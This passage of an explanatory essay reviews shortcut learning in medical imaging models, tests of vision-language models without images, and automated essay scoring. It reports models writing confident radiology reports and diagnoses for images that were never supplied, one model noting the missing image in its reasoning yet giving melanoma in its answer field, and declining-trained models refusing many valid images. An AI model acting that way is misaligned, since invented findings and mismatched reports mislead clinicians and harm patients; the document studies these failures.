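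Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, found that such shortcuts are widespread in popular models trained without labels. In medical and industrial examples, systems built on these models performed significantly worse when the data changed in plausible ways. They traced the problem mainly to biases built into the unsupervised learning methods.

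If the features a model learned in pre-training describe the hospital in detail and the lesion poorly, training on a small labelled set may lead it to rely more on the hospital, as in the theory of available features. Even careful expert labelling may then have no influence on pre-training, the stage at which the model acquired the shortcut.

Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues (2024) concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them. Their review, *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, covered 173 papers published since 2010 and analysed 37 in detail. A related check was also rare in Phuntsho and colleagues' review of adapted foundation models, where only 10 of 705 studies reported whether the model's stated confidence matched how often it was right, or gave another measure of uncertainty.

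### Separating the disease from the patient's sex

Once researchers know the shortcut, they can try to remove it. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared several ways to do this. For one task, detecting pleural effusion in CheXpert images, they linked effusion to sex by selecting training images so that 95% showed either a man with an effusion or a woman without one.

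The simplest remedy, rebalancing, repeats the rare combinations during training until sex no longer predicts the label. Adversarial training adds a second classifier that tries to predict sex from the model's internal numbers, and it adjusts those numbers so that the second classifier fails. Disentanglement splits the internal numbers into two parts, one for the disease and one for sex, and adds a penalty for any statistical dependence between them:

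total loss = label losses + λ × dependence(disease part, sex part)

One measure of dependence is distance correlation, which is zero only if the two parts are independent. Another, called MINE, trains an extra network to estimate how much information the parts share.

Müller and Berens tested the models on CheXpert's ordinary test set and on a set with the link reversed, so that most of the effusions were in women. They also measured how accurately a simple classifier could read the patient's sex from the disease part, where guessing would be 50% accurate.

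| Training method | AUC, ordinary test | AUC, link reversed | Sex read from disease part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Rebalancing with distance correlation | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| MINE | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

The best methods improved on standard training on every measure. But rebalancing alone and rebalancing with distance correlation had almost the same AUCs, even with the link reversed, although their internal representations contained very different amounts of information about sex. This fits the distinction between features that can be read from a model and features it relies on. The model trained with rebalancing alone still encoded sex to some extent, but its diagnoses seem to have depended on it very little.

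On retinal scans, performance was better when the model's internal features revealed less about the shortcut, an artificial image filter planted in the data. When the link between filter and label was reversed, rebalancing alone reached an AUC of 0.90. Combining it with distance correlation raised the AUC to 0.98, while the accuracy of predicting the filter from the internal features fell from 80% to 55%. The rebalanced models varied a lot between training runs, so part of the gap may be chance.

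These methods need a label for the shortcut on every training image, and they remove only that shortcut. Müller and Berens point out that a model may start using another cue once one is removed, as the knee X-ray models did when researchers blocked a shortcut. Training time is a smaller concern, since on the X-rays the combination with distance correlation trained in about 3 minutes and MINE in 52.

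### A teacher trained on clean images

Knowledge distillation does not require labelling the shortcut on every image. Researchers train a small "teacher" model on a subset of images chosen to be free of the shortcut. They then train the full model, the "student", on the remaining images, with an added penalty when its predictions differ from the teacher's. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, this penalty also applies to predictions read from the student's intermediate layers, because the marks planted as shortcuts affected different depths of the network.

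In the harshest test, the researchers added faint noise to the training X-rays so that it correlated perfectly with the pneumothorax label. They measured the AUC on new images where noise was equally common with and without disease, and on images from another hospital. They also measured the sensitivity gap, the difference between the share of cases the model detects when the noise appears as it did in training and the share it detects when the noise does not.

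| Student's training | AUC, noise balanced | AUC, other hospital | Sensitivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images without planted noise | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Noisy images, standard training | 0.49 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Noisy images, with teacher | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.38 |

The teacher restored nearly all the lost accuracy, including at the other hospital. The sensitivity gap shrank much less and was still about three times as large as in the model trained without the noise. A hospital that looked only at AUC would conclude that the repair had worked almost perfectly, even though the student's chance of catching a pneumothorax still depended on the noise.

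The benefit also shrank when the shortcut was weaker. When the noise matched the label in 75% of training images, the gap was 0.45 after standard training and 0.36 with the teacher, a difference well within the variation between runs. At that strength, the improvement was clearer for the planted squares. Comparing only the teacher's and student's final predictions was much less effective, leaving a gap of 0.83 when the noise matched the label perfectly.

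A model that fails a shortcut test may still have learned something about the disease. After standard training with a square placed at random in the linked images, a student's AUC was 0.55 on test images where squares were equally common in both classes. On the same kind of images without squares, its AUC was 0.70, not far below the 0.75 of a model trained on clean data. The student had learned signs of disease, but the square overrode them whenever it was present.

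The method depends on the clean subset, which made up 20% of the training data in the main experiments, though as little as 5% still helped. The researchers had planted the mark, so they knew which images were free of it. In a real archive, someone would have to pick images without drains, markers or any other cue, including those nobody has yet suspected.

### Penalising reliance on one concept

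A model may need to keep a feature that it should not use for a particular decision. For instance, a chest X-ray model that also reports drains has to detect them without treating them as signs of pneumothorax. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore penalises reliance on the feature and leaves the feature in place.

To make a model rely less on an unwanted concept, researchers can first find a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to the concept. They then measure how much the output would change if the numbers moved along that direction, and add the square of that change, multiplied by a weight λ, to the loss. Suppose that a model's last step computes 2*a* + 3*b*, where *a* records the line at the edge of the lung and *b* records the drain. Moving *b* by 1 changes the output by 3, so the penalty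 is 9λ. Training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the 3 towards 0, and *b* can still record the drain.

This is useful when the shortcut matches the label perfectly, because the label loss then doesn't favor the line over the drain. In the CheXpert experiment with drains and pneumothorax, Fel and colleagues report the highest worst-group accuracy the set-up allowed.

They also show why it is hard to erase a feature. Suppose an internal number is 0 when there is no drain, and either +1 or −1, equally often, when there is one. Its average is 0 in both groups, so a method that only compares averages misses the drain, but squaring the number reveals the drain every time. Two common erasure methods left such information in their experiments. This may matter for pathology, where Howard and colleagues could still identify a slide's hospital after evening out the colours. A correction can prevent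 one test from identifying the hospital but leave information that a more flexible network could use to identify it.

### Training on the experts' reasons

All these methods name something that the model should ignore. Developers can also point it to the evidence that experts would use, for instance by adding a term to the loss for the expert's outline of a lesion:

total loss = label loss + λ × outline loss

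Part of the outline loss often comes from the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the two outlines divided by the sum of their areas. If the model and the expert each outline 100 pixels and 50 of them overlap, the score is 100/200, or 0.5, and this part of the loss is 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. A record of where a radiologist's eyes rested can replace the expert's outline, although radiologists also look at places that turn out to be normal.

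Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Classification*, studied a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into small patches. It gave reliable diagnoses from breast ultrasound images, but the patches most closely related to its output often lay outside the lesion. They compared preliminary training on outlines, on matching altered copies of images, and on pairing images with medical text. All three moved the model's emphasis towards the lesion, and they report that pairing with text worked best and also improved accuracy in later diagnostic tasks.

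The medical text for each image came from its label, so it did not describe where the lesion was or what a radiologist had noticed in that patient, and it did not supply the experts' reasons. Any gain in the model came from how medical language relates the diagnoses to one another, or from the different form of training.

The measure of emphasis scores each patch by how similar its internal numbers are to those of the whole image. Patches in a transformer exchange information, so a patch outside the lesion can carry information that came from the lesion. A high score outside the lesion is therefore only a reason to suspect that the model relies on that area. Covering the lesion to see whether the diagnosis changes would be a more direct test.

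Experts can also supply named findings. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict findings, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray, and then to grade the knee from those findings alone. The networks were about as accurate as standard ones, and correcting a wrong finding by hand improved the final grade. This design bases the grade on the experts' reasons, but the findings are themselves expert labels, so a network could still predict them through a shortcut, such as the type of scanner.

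### When the evidence changes and agreement hardly moves

Suppose a developer adds experts' outlines to the training, the maps move onto the lesion, and the AUC stays the same. One explanation is that the old and new features predict the label equally well on this test, as the line and the drain did when they always appeared together. If so, agreement with the expert labels could not have shown which features the model used, before or after the change.

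A second explanation is that the model still relies on a shortcut. In the earlier example with two features, the shortcut added information, and a model restricted to the experts' sign scored 0.76 on the internal test, against 0.94 for the best combination. Removing such a shortcut should lower internal agreement. If agreement doesn't fall, the model may have found a substitute, or the outline term may have changed the maps without changing what decides the diagnosis. Editing the lesion and the suspected shortcut in new images would help to tell these cases apart.

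A successful correction can slightly lower a model's overall accuracy. In an invented example, the presence or absence of a chest drain correctly predicts disease in 950 of 1,000 patients but not in the other 50, such as people with an untreated pneumothorax. The original model is right about 95% of the 950 and 20% of the 50, while the corrected model is right about 90% of both groups. Overall accuracy therefore falls from about 91% to 90%, even though accuracy for the 50 rises from 20% to 90%.

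| Model | Right among the 950 | Right among the 50 | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 902 | 10 | 912 |
| Corrected | 855 | 45 | 900 |

The corrected model agrees with the experts on 12 fewer patients overall, but it is right about 35 more of the patients with untreated disease. A developer who chose by overall agreement would keep the original model. Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on the harm from each kind of mistake, and the hospital can weigh those harms only if it has counted the 50 patients with untreated disease separately.

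## Models that answer questions about images and explain their answers

The models in the previous sections turn an image into scores for a fixed list of findings. A vision-language model takes an image and a question, and answers in words. Developers usually build one by joining an image network to a language model already trained on a large amount of text. They then train the combination on images, questions and correct answers. A correct answer lowers the training loss whether the model got it from the image or from the question.

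Models that answer questions about images can also take shortcuts from the wording of the question. If a quiz shows an X-ray and mentions a patient with a fever and a productive cough, a model can choose "pneumonia" from the text alone, because those symptoms and that diagnosis often appear together in medical writing. Doctors would use the symptoms too, but the text can also give away the answer for reasons unrelated to medicine, such as the question writer's habits or a website in the training data that printed the question with its answer.

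Researchers needed maps or edited images to learn what a classifier relied on, but a vision-language model can write an explanation with its answer. For example, it may write that there is a fine line at the edge of the lung and then name a pneumothorax. It produces both the explanation and the answer by choosing likely words, so the explanation can be convincing without describing what produced the answer. An explanation that matches the experts' reasons therefore doesn't establish that the model used those reasons.

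### GPT-4V on a medical journal's quiz

In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested an early model of this kind, OpenAI's GPT-4 with Vision (GPT-4V), on 207 five-option multiple-choice questions from the Image Challenge, a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). They asked GPT-4V to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and reason step by step to an answer. Nine physicians answered the questions in their own specialties, first from memory and then with reference sources, and graded GPT-4V's description, recalled knowledge and reasoning against the journal's official explanations.

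GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly and the physicians answered 77.8% correctly from memory, a difference that was not statistically significant. With reference sources, the physicians answered 95.2% correctly. GPT-4V correctly answered 36 of the 46 questions that the physicians missed from memory.

GPT-4V's explanations were much weaker than its answers. For 60 (35.5%) of the 169 questions it answered correctly, at least one section of the explanation was flawed. The description of the image was flawed in 46 of them, the reasoning in 21 and the medical knowledge in 15. In one case GPT-4V correctly named malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, came from the same disease.

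GPT-4V may have used the right part of the image and described it badly, just as a saliency map can be a poor record of what a classifier uses, so a flawed description does not prove that the answer came from a shortcut. The grading was also uncertain. One physician graded each question, and when others regraded the 34 internal medicine questions, the kappa for agreement between graders was 0.470 for the image descriptions and 0.698 for the reasoning. Nobody graded the physicians' reasons, so the study can't show whether experts who choose the right answer make fewer such mistakes.

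### Taking the image away

A more direct check is to remove the image and see how much of the score remains. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Readiness* with six models on the NEJM quiz and a similar one from the medical journal *JAMA*. Because a question's text can contain real medical evidence, they also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. A typical one asks only "What is the diagnosis?" Guessing among the five options would give 20%. The table shows accuracy with the image and then without it for four of the models.

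| Model | NEJM quiz (743 questions) | JAMA quiz (1,141) | NEJM questions that need the image (175) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% → 67.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 66.3% → 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% → 65.0% | 84.8% → 74.9% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9% → 67.0% | 84.8% → 82.7% | 61.7% → 37.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% → 37.3% | 69.9% → 68.9% | 46.3% → 3.4% |

GPT-4o scored below chance on the last set because it often refused to answer without the image. A doctor would want that behaviour, but the scoring counts a refusal as a mistake.

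Gu and colleagues then changed the answer options to find out why GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the image. When they replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, its accuracy fell to 20.0%, the same as guessing. Its advantage over guessing therefore depended on the original set of options. It may have learned which diagnoses tend to be correct when listed with certain others, or its training data may have included the questions from the web. In another version, they replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", which was the sensible choice without an image. GPT-5's accuracy rose to 42.9%, which suggests that it mostly ruled out "Unknown" and chose among the other four options.

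In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) repeated the removal test with newer models on six public benchmarks, without telling the models that the images were missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. This ratio overstates how much the models rely on shortcuts, because some guesses are correct by chance. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 70% of the time with images would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random.

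The raw accuracies are easier to interpret. For two benchmarks with five options per question, MicroVQA (microscope images) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medical cases), the paper's counts give these figures:

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% |
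| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% |

All three models scored well above 20% without images. Asadi and colleagues write that every model's score without images was larger than its gain from adding them, but in these counts Gemini 3 Pro's gain was larger on both benchmarks. The counts may come from separate runs. Either way, the model with the best score on both benchmarks also depended most on the images.

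### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

Asadi's team also trained a small text-only language model, a version of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out test questions, it outscored all the leading image-reading models and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen 2.5 came out before ReXVQA, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the test answers.

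The model was trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind and learned which wordings and options go with which answers, so its margin over the radiologists does not mean that it knows more radiology. The radiologists had no such practice and were presumably trying to read the X-rays. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the image, especially if its developers trained it on the public ReXVQA questions.

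Benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this method misses many of them. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks they tested when it was told the image had been removed and asked for a best guess than when the image was removed without notice. On MMMU-Pro, a general academic benchmark, it did worse when asked to guess in 23 of 30 subjects and better in 5.

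They suggest that a model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it answers as if an image were there, but answers more cautiously when told to guess. They accept that this is an inference. The guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, so the changed instructions may explain part of the difference. Either way, removing only the questions that a model gets right when told to guess will leave others that it can answer without the image.

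### Describing an image that isn't there

Asadi and colleagues also sent models 200 questions, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", with no image attached. On average, all the models they tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered more than 60% of the questions without mentioning the missing image or expressing any doubt. GPT-5 wrote a normal-looking radiology report for one missing X-ray. When the instructions told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most of them answered as if they had the image 90–100% of the time.

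Another language model judged the answers and counted any that neither expressed doubt nor mentioned the missing image, so both a bare "yes" and a detailed invention could count. The detailed inventions matter most for judging the value of explanations. Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between the descriptions that models wrote with and without an image. Their small text-only model also wrote explanations comparable to those of the large image-reading models. A doctor therefore cannot tell from a fluent description of an X-ray whether the model used the X-ray.

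In practice, the risk is that an upload fails and nobody notices. When Asadi's team asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing scans and photographs 200 times for each type of image, it often answered "normal" but named diseases more often overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompts stated that one image was attached, as the software around a model might if the file had been lost. In the companies' ordinary chat apps, the models more often reported that an image was missing, but adding this statement made their failure rates similar to those in the first test.

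Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, ran a related test on three later models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. He asked each for a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, brain scan or photograph of a mole without providing the image, and varied the patient's stated age, sex and race. Gemini almost always refused. Claude refused every time for 30 of the 36 combinations of patient and image type. GPT-5.4 named a disease in at least some runs for every combination. In 77 of 100 runs, it said a 32-year-old Black man with no X-ray had sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease.

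Claude's exceptions depended on small details. It diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 runs for a 65-year-old white man asking about a "skin mole", but refused in all 100 runs when the word was "skin lesion". In 62 of the 94, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that there was no image, but still named melanoma in the separate diagnosis field. A program that read only that field would pass on the diagnosis without the warning that a doctor reading the reasoning would see.

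Melanoma is more common in older white men, and Vohra notes that his test cannot distinguish a biased model from one that has learned the disease rates. Guesses based on disease rates could agree with experts fairly often across many patients, but they would not use any information about an individual patient's mole. The refusals by Claude and Gemini suggest that some newer models handle a missing image better, although Vohra's prompts required a fixed answer format and his rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. He did not test how much the models use an image when they have one.

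### Swapping the patient and hiding the finding

To measure that, researchers have to keep the question the same and change the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested nine systems on 2,575 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Most questions asked whether a finding was present, and the labels came from radiologists' reports or outlines radiologists had drawn. Another 723 asked whether a sentence from a report, often with a planted error, accurately described the X-ray.

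Six of the systems were vision-language models. Two were language models that received no image, and one was RAD-DINO, an image network with a simple classifier that ignores the question's wording. The team asked each question up to four times:

- with the original X-ray;
- with an X-ray from another patient who had the same label for that finding;
- with a black rectangle over the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding;
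- with a black rectangle of the same size elsewhere.

The last two tests require a marked area, so they use only the 452 questions that have one. If a model answers correctly because it uses the finding, covering the finding should change its answer and covering another area should not. The rectangle over the other area is a control, because any black patch might disturb the model.

| System | Correct answers | Correct answers that changed when the finding was covered | Answers that stayed the same when another area was covered | Correct answers that stayed the same with another patient's X-ray |
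|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 66.2% | 33.2% | 96.0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 24.5% | 90.3% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 62.9% | 17.5% | 90.1% | 78.7% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 60.1% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 58.8% | 6.4% | 99.5% | 82.1% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 55.3% | 33.5% | 94.4% | 76.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 51.4% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (no image) | 45.5% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
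| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 43.0% | 40.0% | 56.0% | 84.5% |

The text-only MedGemma came within 5.7 points of the best system on the questions that both answered. LLaVA-Med received the X-rays but answered yes to nearly every question. Covering the finding with a rectangle changed 40.0% of Mistral's correct answers, but there were only 25 of these, and covering an irrelevant area changed its answers about as often, so the 40.0% is not evidence that it used the finding. For Gemma-4-26B, covering the finding changed 33.2% of correct answers and covering another area changed 4.0% of answers. The difference of about 29 points is reasonable evidence that it used the marked area for some questions.

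Swapping in another patient's X-ray with the same label cannot distinguish a perfect reader from a model that ignores the image, because both would give the same answer as before and score 100%. A score below 100% shows that the image affected the answers, but on a question about a finding, any correct answer that changed became wrong. Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge that swapping in an X-ray with the opposite label would have been a useful addition.

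*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) compares each model's answer when given the real image with its answers when given a blank image, no image, the same image cut into shuffled patches, and a similar-looking image with a different correct answer. A model that ignores the image cannot be right about both of the similar-looking images, so this pair helps distinguish models that use the image to find the correct answer from models whose answers merely change when the image does.

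The rates in the third column of the table are probably too low. A radiologist reviewed 120 of the marked areas and judged that only 48.3% of them fully contained the evidence. For fluid in the lungs, which tends to spread widely, only 1 of 15 areas did. A model could read such an X-ray correctly and still keep its answer when the rectangle covered only part of the fluid. When the team counted only the areas that contained all the evidence, Gemma's rate rose to 43.9%, but the three systems at zero stayed at zero.

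The models used the marked area more for some findings and types of X-ray than for others. When that area was covered, GPT-5 changed 50% of its correct answers about an enlarged heart but none about atelectasis. Gemma changed 73.0% of its correct answers on standard back-to-front X-rays and 25.1% on front-to-back ones, which hospitals often take at the bedside of sicker patients.

Lotfinia and colleagues report that the image-using language models were much more confident when an answer depended on the finding. Gemma's average confidence was 97.5% for those answers and 45.6% for its other correct ones. The gap may be an artefact of their formula, which defines confidence as the probability of "yes". The correct answer was "yes" for every question with a marked area, while many of the other correct answers were "no", so a model that was sure of every answer would show the same kind of gap.

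### The comparison with radiologists

Two radiologists answered 80 of the questions about findings, with the original X-rays and with both kinds of rectangle. The radiologist the team used as the reference was right on 81.3%, and the text-only MedGemma was right on 83.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.5-point difference was −10 to +15 points, so the study could not show which was more accurate.

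That is not evidence that they were equally good. To show equivalence, researchers choose a margin in advance, which is the largest difference they would consider unimportant, say 5 points, and check whether the whole interval lies within it. Lotfinia and colleagues say they ran no such test. An interval from −10 to +15 would have failed it with any margin below 15 points.

The choice of questions further weakens the comparison. LLaVA-Med, which nearly always says yes, scored 100% on the 78 questions for which it gave a usable answer, so the finding must have been present in all 78, and probably in all 80. If so, accuracy only measures how often each reader said yes (67 times for the text-only model and 65 for the radiologist), with no penalty for reporting disease in a healthy patient.

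The prompt can also affect how often a language model says yes. On another sample of 100 questions, the text-only MedGemma's accuracy fell from 88% to 35% when the prompt began by telling it that it was a radiologist, while DeepSeek's rose from 38% to 98%. LLaVA-Med again scored 100% with both prompts, so "yes" was probably always the correct answer in this sample too. With a slightly different prompt, the text-only model might have seemed far worse or far better than the radiologist.

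The radiologists are also an uncertain standard. The reference reader changed 23.1% of correct answers when the finding was covered, a rate similar to those of several models that use the images. The second radiologist answered 58.8% of the questions correctly and never changed an answer when the finding was covered. Agreement between the two was low (kappa 0.224), even for a task on which experts often disagree. The second radiologist presumably looked at the X-rays, so never changing an answer does not prove that a reader ignored the image. We know that the text-only models did not use the images because they never received them.

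### Whether the benchmarks are at fault

A developer could reply that these results show a problem with the tests, since a model does nothing wrong by answering a question from its text when the text is enough, and a doctor might do the same. Gu and colleagues provide some support for this. They asked three clinicians to rate how much each of several benchmarks required the image, and the clinicians agreed closely (multi-rater kappa of 0.90). They judged that the text was enough for most of the JAMA quiz, where GPT-5 lost only 4 points without images, but that the NEJM quiz relied heavily on the images, and there it lost 13.

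Lotfinia's questions have a similar weakness. By the published counts, answering yes to every question about a finding and no to every question about a sentence would be right roughly 66–70% of the time, depending on how one scores 100 normal X-rays. None of the nine systems scored above 66.2%. On a second set of questions, drawn from CheXpert, the text-only MedGemma scored 54.4%, no better than LLaVA-Med, which answered yes to every question. The best vision-language model's lead over the text-only MedGemma grew from 5.7 to 8.6 points, so part of the text-only model's performance on the first set came from the make-up of that set.

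There is also good evidence that leading models do use images. Gu and colleagues took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpreted the fall as a sign of brittleness, but accepted that the new images may have been harder. However, a model that ignored the images would give the same answer both times, so it could be right at most once per question and its two scores could total at most 100%. GPT-5's scores total 135%, so it must have changed its answer to match the image on at least about a third of the questions.

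Asadi and colleagues tried to repair the benchmarks by removing every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image. This removed 77% of MicroVQA and 74% of MedXpertQA-MM. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA with images fell from 61.5% before the removal to 15.4% after it.

The filter removes too much, though. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on about 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³), even if the text contains no clue. The filter also keeps the questions on which the text misled all three models, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% that guessing would give. The filtered scores are therefore poor estimates of how well the models read images, and Asadi and colleagues advise using them only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

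The reply is therefore right about what the scores show, but it does not justify the reports that models wrote on missing X-rays. Those 200 questions did not instruct the models to pick an option, so they should have asked for the image. The reply also does not explain the results for LLaVA-Med, which received the X-rays and gave the same answer regardless.

### Testing the explanation and teaching models to decline

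Yes-or-no questions don't test report writing, the task many hospitals would want these models for. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes a test for written findings. A program finds the part of the image that a phrase such as "fluid at the left base" refers to, disrupts that part and asks the model the same question again. If the model repeats the phrase unchanged, it may not have based the phrase on that part of the image. The test doesn't need an expert report, so a hospital could run it on its own cases. Its weak point is the program, which can pick the wrong region. When the program finds no region, the test disrupts the whole image.

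A model that depends on the image should also stop answering when the image becomes unreadable. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) tests this by adding increasing noise or blur to images that MedGemma had judged correctly. At the damage level the paper treats as the breaking point, MedGemma still gave a diagnosis for 64.8% of 256 retinal photographs with added noise and 16.0% with blur. It almost never declined to diagnose skin images under either kind of damage. The retinal rates depend heavily on a cut-off that the researchers chose, and both exceeded 90% with other settings.

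Developers can train or instruct models to decline more often, but the models then also decline when they have a usable image. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), one prompt cut the rate of unsupported answers to 1.3%, but the model then refused 72.6% of the questions about real images. A version trained to decline gave unsupported answers 5.8% of the time and wrongly declined to answer for 24.0% of real images.

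## Essay scoring by measurable stand-ins for quality

Ellis Page, the first developer of automated essay scoring, began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. He chose his stand-ins for good writing himself and published the list, whereas nobody designed the X-ray models to rely on drains or scanner markers, and researchers found those shortcuts only after training. Davis (1965) criticised Page's project in *Look Upon Ayodha*, a memorandum for the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation that later developed its own scoring program.

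### Proxes and trins

In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, Page used *trin* for an intrinsic quality that readers care about, such as apt choice of words, and *prox* for something a computer can measure that tends to accompany a trin, such as the share of uncommon words. He first wanted to simulate teachers' grades "without great concern about the way this judgment was produced". He treated a true analysis of the essay as a separate and harder goal.

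In the first trial, at least four teachers independently judged each of 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured 30 proxes, including the numbers of words, commas and spelling errors. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, then gave each prox a weight *b* so that the weighted sum

predicted grade = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × words + *b*₂ × commas + …

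came as close as possible to the teachers' grades. The best single predictors were the variation in word length, which had a correlation of 0.53 with the grades, and average word length, at 0.51. The number of words had a correlation of 0.32. The full sum reached 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Page also tested the method on new essays, fitting the weights on 138 essays and grading 138 others that four teachers had judged. He printed the correlations between the five judges under the heading "Which One is the Computer?" All ten correlations lay between 0.44 and 0.61. Whichever judge was the computer, its average correlation with the other four was between 0.50 and 0.57. But when teachers agree with each other only this much, a program can match their level of agreement while missing much of what each of them values.

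Critics had told Page that a computer might grade spelling and punctuation but never creativity. He asked teachers to rate 256 essays on five traits, with eight teachers rating each essay, and used the same 30 proxes to predict their ratings. His predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.71 for creativity and 0.69 for mechanics. These correlations could arise because creative students use longer and more varied words, or because teachers who like an essay's vocabulary rate it higher on everything.

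Page acknowledged that the program largely ignored word order. Shuffling the words within each sentence would make an essay unreadable but hardly change most of the 30 counts. He still claimed that, if expert ratings were an acceptable goal, the program had apparently reached it, and that his newest versions apparently did better than an individual expert teacher.

### The invitation to fool e-rater

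ETS has used its own program, e-rater, since 1999. In *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater V.2*, Attali and Burstein (2006) present a version with a small set of features that they call intuitive and meaningful. The features are named after qualities of writing, but the program measures stand-ins for those qualities. The writing scholar Les Perelman explains how it computes some of them in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*. "Organization" is the number of sections, usually paragraphs, and "development" is their average length in words. "Lexical complexity" combines the length of the words with how rare they are.

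ETS researchers invited writing specialists to try to make e-rater give essays higher or lower scores than they deserved. This directly tested the stand-ins, because a writer can raise them on purpose without improving the essay. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) concluded in *Stumping E-Rater* that the program may grade inaccurately if it is the only grader in an important exam. One of its weaknesses was repetitive essays, but newer versions flag them and send them straight to human raters, according to a later summary, *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014).

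The same researchers also compared scores with evidence of writing skill from outside the test. A companion chapter to ETS's *Overview of Automated Scoring for the GRE General Test* reports on about 1,700 students who planned to attend graduate school. Each wrote two essays for the GRE, an American admissions exam, and supplied two pieces of college coursework. E-rater was within one point of the human score on 93% of essays, and two human raters were within one point of each other on 99%. Such figures overstate any grader's accuracy, because a grader who gave every essay a 4 would be within one point on every essay scored 3, 4 or 5.

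The coursework is more informative. When trained raters graded it, their grades correlated at 0.31 with the GRE essay scores given by one human reader and at 0.24 with e-rater's scores. Adding e-rater to one reader raised the correlation to 0.33, while adding a second reader raised it to 0.38. One reader's scores correlated at 0.13 with the grades professors had given the same coursework, and e-rater's correlated at 0.12. E-rater's scores therefore reflected something about writing beyond the test itself, but all these correlations are weak, and a second reader usually added more than e-rater did.

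### Nine commercial engines in 2012

In April 2012 Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner presented a comparison of nine companies' scoring engines on essays from school tests in six states. They concluded that the engines' scores were similar to those of human readers, and newspapers reported that software could grade as well as people. Perelman (*Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, 2024) argues that the method favoured the engines. Shermis and Hamner compared each human reader with the other reader, but each engine with the official score, which usually depended on both readers.

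In four of the eight essay sets, which contained 55% of the essays, the official score was the higher of the two readers' scores, so an engine could improve its agreement by rounding up. The states had also graded these essays on how well students understood a text, not on how well they wrote.

One of the main measures was quadratic weighted kappa. Like Cohen's kappa, it corrects for chance agreement, but it weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss. It can be high even when exact matches are rare. On essay set 7, with official scores from 0 to 24, the median engine matched the official score exactly on only 12% of essays but had a weighted kappa of 0.77.

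For two sets, the published correlations allow a fairer comparison. If the official score is the sum of two readers' scores, and the engine agrees equally well with both readers, then

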